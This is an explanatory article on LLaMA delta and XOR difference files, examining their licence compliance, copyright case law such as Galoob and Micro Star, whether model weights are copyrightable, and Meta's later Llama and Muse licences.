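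Applying the deltas also took considerable work. Besides the memory and tokenizer problems, the first Vicuna deltas worked only with FastChat 0.1.10 or earlier, while the version 1.1 deltas needed FastChat 0.2.1 or later. MiniGPT-4 used the first version, so its developers had to tell users to install the old FastChat release. FastChat's developers also warned that the conversion sometimes left out a small file describing special tokens, which users had to copy by hand. With complete models, LMSYS could do the conversion once and check the result before anyone downloaded it.

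Other groups kept the format a little longer. In June, the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, published Tülu, a family of LLaMA models fine-tuned on a mixture of instruction datasets. *Tulu 30B* is a model diff, and its instructions are for users who already have LLaMA in the Transformers format. The institute included Meta's original licence with its own and linked to Hugging Face's guide for getting the base weights, but did not suggest an unofficial copy.

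Meta removed the main reason for delta and XOR files on 18 July, when it released Llama 2. The new licence, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement 2023* (2023), gives licensees the right to "use, reproduce, distribute, copy, create derivative works of, and make modifications to" the model, and does not limit them to non-commercial research. Its definition of Llama 2 also expressly includes "trained model weights", unlike the surviving copy of the first licence.

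Someone who fine-tuned Llama 2 could therefore publish the complete model, as long as they gave recipients a copy of the agreement and kept a copyright notice with Meta's materials. Licensees still had to follow Meta's acceptable use policy and could not use the model or its output to improve any other large language model. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users at the time of the release needed separate permission. Developers could meet all of these conditions while distributing a working model, so they no longer needed to leave out Meta's weights.

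Meta still required users to share their contact details before downloading Llama 2 from its Hugging Face page, but under the licence other users could now legally offer the same weights elsewhere. TheBloke's *Llama-2-70B-fp16*, for example, is a copy of the largest model and includes the copyright notice that the licence requires. In April, by contrast, TheBloke had needed an unofficial copy of LLaMA to make the merged Koala.

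LMSYS switched to Llama 2 within two weeks of its release. On 1 August, it released Vicuna version 1.5 in 7B and 13B sizes, along with versions that could handle up to 16,000 tokens at a time.

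## Whether the files complied with the licence, and what became of such licences after 2023

### What the licence allowed

Meta's licence let researchers distribute derivative works for their own non-commercial research, so the publishers of delta and XOR files overstated the restriction when they said the licence prevented them from releasing complete models. Section 3 lists what must accompany any derivative work a licensee distributes, which would be unnecessary if all distribution were forbidden.

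The harder problem was that researchers could not pass on their permission from Meta. If copyright covered the weights, anyone who downloaded a complete fine-tune needed Meta's permission too. Some open-source licences solve this by giving every recipient a licence directly from the original owner, but Meta's licence had no such clause.

Recipients were arguably licensed anyway, because the licence's opening paragraphs let a person accept the terms by using the software, and section 3 required distributors to pass on a copy of the licence. But Meta was screening applicants and sending takedown notices, so it probably did not intend to license everyone who came across a copy. The permission also covered only the licensee's own research purposes, which was hard to reconcile with a public download open to companies and hobbyists.

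A difference file avoided the problem by leaving each user to get LLaMA from Meta. An approved researcher had already accepted the licence, which allowed them to create derivative works, including by merging LLaMA with the difference file. The publisher needed to license only its own contribution. In principle, the same researcher could also have received the complete model lawfully. In practice, releasing a difference file meant the publisher did not have to check who had Meta's approval, because people without LLaMA could not use the file. After the leak, however, people could have LLaMA without that approval.

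### The case against the files

Critics can argue that the file was a derivative work, which US copyright law defines to include any form in which somebody has "recast, transformed, or adapted" an existing work. The publisher had fine-tuned LLaMA and then needed LLaMA again to calculate the delta. If the delta was a derivative work, people without Meta's approval had no more right to download it than the complete model. The publisher would also have had to attach Meta's licence, as the Allen Institute did.

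The licence also forbade researchers to help others with prohibited uses. These included any use that broke an applicable law, but did not expressly include using LLaMA without approval. A publisher who helped someone copy LLaMA unlawfully could therefore breach the licence, but only if copyright covered the weights.

In *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, decided on 25 March 2026, the US Supreme Court narrowed copyright law's rules on helping others to infringe. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), a party is liable for contributing to infringement only if it induced the infringement or provided a service tailored to it. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers* explains that a service is not tailored to infringement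 if it has substantial lawful uses.

Difference files had a lawful use, because approved researchers could apply them within the licence. Whether a publisher induced infringement depends more on what it told its users. Stability AI sent people to Meta for the original weights, whereas OpenAssistant and MiniGPT-4's developers also pointed them to unofficial sources, which looks more like a way around the licence. However, the Supreme Court's case concerned an internet provider, and the word "assist" in Meta's licence may cover more than the copyright rule does.

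California law governed the licence, which required any lawsuit to take place in San Mateo County. Federal courts there follow the Ninth Circuit appeals court, which had twice ruled on products that altered video games without copying them outright.

### The Game Genie ruling

The Ninth Circuit's *Lewis Galoob Toys, Inc. v. Nintendo of America, Inc.* (1992) concerned the Game Genie, a device that fitted between a game cartridge and a Nintendo console. When a player entered a code, the device replaced a single byte of the data passing from the cartridge to the console. This could give a character extra lives or let it float over obstacles. The data on the cartridge stayed the same, and the effects were temporary.

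Nintendo argued that the altered display was a derivative work, but the court disagreed because a derivative work must incorporate the protected work in some "concrete or permanent form". It noted that the Game Genie was useless by itself and did not replace demand for Nintendo's cartridges. It compared the device to a kaleidoscope, which does not necessarily create an unlawful derivative work when somebody points it at protected art.

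The court also considered what would follow if the displays were derivative works. Nintendo had accused Galoob only of contributing to infringement by players. The court found the players' use fair because it was private and non-commercial, so Galoob was not liable for helping them.

Much of this reasoning favours the publishers of difference files. A delta, too, is useless without the original weights. If merging the two for private, non-commercial purposes is fair use, the publisher has a defence against a claim of contributory infringement.

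The comparison with the Game Genie fails once the user has merged the files, because the Game Genie's changes disappeared when play ended, while merging a delta produced a permanent model that the user could copy or post online. The fair-use reasoning also depended on players having paid for their games. Someone who merged a delta with leaked weights had not obtained those weights from their owner, so a court could treat that person less favourably.

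### The Duke Nukem ruling

Six years later, in *Micro Star v. FormGen Inc* (1998), the Ninth Circuit reached the opposite result. FormGen and its partners owned the shooting game Duke Nukem 3D, which came with a program for building new levels. They encouraged players to share their levels online for free. Micro Star, a software distributor, downloaded 300 of these levels and sold them on a CD.

Each level was stored in a MAP file, which specified where the game should place its images but contained none of them. The court compared this to a paint-by-numbers kit, in which the instructions specify blue for a section but the paint comes from elsewhere. Micro Star argued that the files therefore copied nothing.

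The court rejected this argument. It held that an exact description of a display could be a permanent form of that display, as sheet music is of a melody. It also held that Micro Star had copied the game's story, because the new levels were sequels about the same character in the same world. A book about Duke Nukem would infringe for the same reason, even without pictures. The case was at an early stage, so the court decided only that FormGen was likely to win.

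A delta is more like a MAP file than like the Game Genie, because it is a permanent file made for one particular product and, combined with that product, specifies the whole result. Under *Micro Star*, a publisher could not defend a delta just by pointing out that it contained none of Meta's weights.

But the court did not hold that every add-on file infringes. It said in a footnote that if another game could use the same MAP files to tell a story about a man killing saltshakers in a beige maze, the files would not incorporate Duke Nukem's protected expression. LLaMA's weights have no characters or plot for a delta to continue. To apply the ruling, a court would have to identify some expression of Meta's in the weights and explain how the delta used it.

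*No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training* (2026) reads *Micro Star* more broadly. It argues that a model's weights can be an infringing copy of its training texts, and cites the ruling as holding that numerical files infringed because they were machine-readable instructions for recreating protected works. On that reading, a delta would probably infringe too, since a script follows it number by number to recreate a modified LLaMA. The *Micro Star* opinion offers less support for this, because the court relied on the game's story as well as on the precision of the instructions.

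The groups that released difference files were also in a stronger position on the facts than Micro Star, which sold other people's levels for profit. The court said that FormGen might have given up its right to stop players from distributing free levels, but not its right to profit from them. Meta, too, had permitted non-commercial derivative works, so research groups that gave their files away were closer to the players who shared levels than to Micro Star.

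### Whether copyright covers weights

Both analogies apply only if copyright covers LLaMA's weights. If it does not, a delta cannot infringe Meta's copyright, however closely the delta depends on the weights.

In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue that US copyright probably does not protect model weights, mainly because it requires a human author. The Copyright Office likens a person who only prompts an AI system to someone instructing a commissioned artist, because the system determines how to carry out the instructions. Henderson and Lemley think the same reasoning applies to training, since developers choose the data and methods but an automated process sets the billions of individual weights.

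They also argue that weights are functional. Copyright protects the way an author expresses an idea but not a procedure or method of operation, and weights are in effect the procedure a model uses to turn an input into an output.

One objection is that copyright does protect object code, the ones and zeros of a computer program, even though a machine produces it and people can't readily read it. Someone who downloads a model copies every number, much as someone who pirates a program copies every bit. Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiler produces object code from source code that a person wrote, whereas weights have no human-written original.

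A developer might instead claim the weights as a compilation of its training data. The United States protects a compilation only if its selection or arrangement is creative, and Henderson and Lemley doubt that automated collection and filtering of web pages would qualify. The claim would also be awkward for the developer, because if weights contain the training data in some form, the writers of that data have a stronger argument that the model infringes their rights. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) suggests that weights might count as a copy or derivative work of individual training samples.

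Other writers give developers a better chance of holding copyright in weights. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* leaves open whether choosing the data, algorithms and parameters is enough to make somebody the author of the weights. The Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases* (2024) suggests that high-level control of training might be enough for authorship, but treats the functional nature of weights as a harder obstacle. It also considers the European Union's separate database right, which requires a systematic or methodical arrangement. This may be difficult to show for weights, though the EU's top court has interpreted databases broadly enough to include a topographical map.

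In 2025, a US appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that copyright requires a human author. According to Penn Libraries, Stephen Thaler had tried to register a work with his AI system as its author. The ruling supports Henderson and Lemley's starting point but does not settle the status of weights, because Thaler had listed only the machine, whereas Meta could name its researchers as authors and argue that their choices shaped the result.

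A Chinese court came closer to the issue on 31 March 2025. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, had accused the company behind a rival app, B612, of using a model Douyin had trained to turn selfies into animated characters. The National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Models Can Be Protected with the Anti-Unfair Competition Law* (2025) reports that the Beijing Intellectual Property Court found the two companies' models highly similar in structure and parameters. The court ruled for Douyin under unfair competition law, not copyright law, because Douyin had invested heavily in its model and gained a commercial advantage from it.

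This approach could protect a company's weights from a direct competitor without treating them as a creative work, but it would be harder to use against a university that released a free research model. Henderson and Lemley warn that US federal copyright law may also block state-law claims that would restore control over material copyright leaves unprotected.

The argument that nobody owns copyright in weights also weakens the fine-tuners' own terms. Stanford and CarperAI put non-commercial Creative Commons licences on their difference files, and these licences grant permission under copyright. If there is no copyright in the weights, Stanford and CarperAI have little to enforce.

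### Contract and people who never agreed

Even without copyright, Meta could argue that approved researchers had made a contract. A contract binds only the people who agreed to it, whereas copyright binds strangers as well. This makes the source of a user's LLaMA copy important:

| | Contract with Meta | Copyright, if it covers weights |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher who got LLaMA from Meta | Bound | Licensed for non-commercial research |
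| Approved user who merged the files | Bound | Licensed for non-commercial research |
| User with a leaked copy | Probably not bound | No licence, unless use alone counted as acceptance |

Under the licence, using LLaMA counted as agreeing to its terms, but that does not make every user a party to it. Henderson and Lemley note that most US courts require reasonable notice of online terms. Someone who downloaded the torrent might never have seen Meta's terms. Models also often reappear on other sites with their terms altered or missing.

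Even approved researchers might not have been bound by every term of the contract, because some US courts refuse to enforce a term that forbids copying something copyright does not protect. But Meta could end their licence at any time, so a university that wanted future access to Meta's models had good reason to be cautious, whatever a court might decide about copyright.

The claim of compliance was reasonable for a group that had accepted the licence and told users to do the same, because the format kept Meta's weights out of the release and left Meta to decide who could use them. Publishers who helped users find unofficial copies had a weaker claim, since they cited Meta's approval process as the reason for the format while telling people how to avoid it.

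No court has had to choose between these readings. Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2024 that they knew of no model developer that had sued to enforce its responsible-use terms. They also wrote that Meta gave up sending takedown notices as LLaMA spread and people began to contest the notices. The only document they cite for this is Meta's notice to GitHub, so it remains uncertain why Meta stopped.

### Later licences and Meta's return to open weights

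Llama 2's licence let developers publish complete fine-tunes, and Meta's later licences set more detailed terms for them. Henderson and Lemley note that by July 2024 Meta had dropped its ban on using Llama's output to improve other language models, but required developers to put "Llama" at the beginning of a derivative model's name.

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) applies a version of this rule to anyone who uses Llama 4 or its output to "create, train, fine tune, or otherwise improve an AI model" and then distributes that model. Anyone who distributes Llama 4 or a derivative work of it must also display "Built with Llama".

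The agreement does not define "derivative works" or say whether a delta or a LoRA adapter is one. But the naming rule depends on how the developer made the model, and it would apply to a distributed fine-tune even if the file contained none of Meta's original weights. Under the agreement, developers own the derivative works they make, subject to Meta's ownership of the original materials.

Meta's licence for Llama 4 is no longer limited to applicants approved for research, and people can accept it by using or distributing any part of Llama 4. Someone who receives a complete fine-tune with a copy of the licence can therefore accept its terms directly. This largely removes the problem that difference files were meant to solve, although the largest companies still need separate permission.

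Other developers have written their own terms. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* explains that standard open-source licences cannot prohibit particular uses, so companies that want such restrictions need a different licence. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) finds that leading releases still rely on custom licences, and that there is no consensus on whether standard open-source terms can govern weights.

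People who publish fine-tunes still have to check each model's terms. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, advises companies to confirm that they may redistribute derivative weights, and to investigate the licensing history of any model they get through an intermediary. That advice would have applied to the merged Koala and Vicuna models, because the people who posted them for download could not give users rights that only Meta could grant.

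California has also relied on licences to control modified models. Its AI Transparency Act requires developers of covered AI systems to make licensees preserve a hidden marker in the content those systems generate. If a developer learns that a licensee has altered a system so that it can no longer add the marker, the developer must revoke the licence within 96 hours. Henderson and Lemley caution lawmakers against relying on licences that courts may not enforce, and recommend prohibiting harmful uses by statute.

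In April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark, its first new model after Llama 4, as a hosted service without downloadable weights. In August, it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, with open weights under Apache 2.0. Willison (2026) welcomed the standard licence as an improvement on the "janky" Llama licences. A year earlier, he had argued that the Llama terms were becoming a liability because developers could choose capable open-weight models from Google, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen instead.

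Apache 2.0 lets anyone who receives a copy of Muse Glimmer fine-tune it and publish the complete model if they meet a few conditions, such as including the licence and marking changed files. Recipients of the fine-tuned model do not need to apply to Meta or find the original weights.
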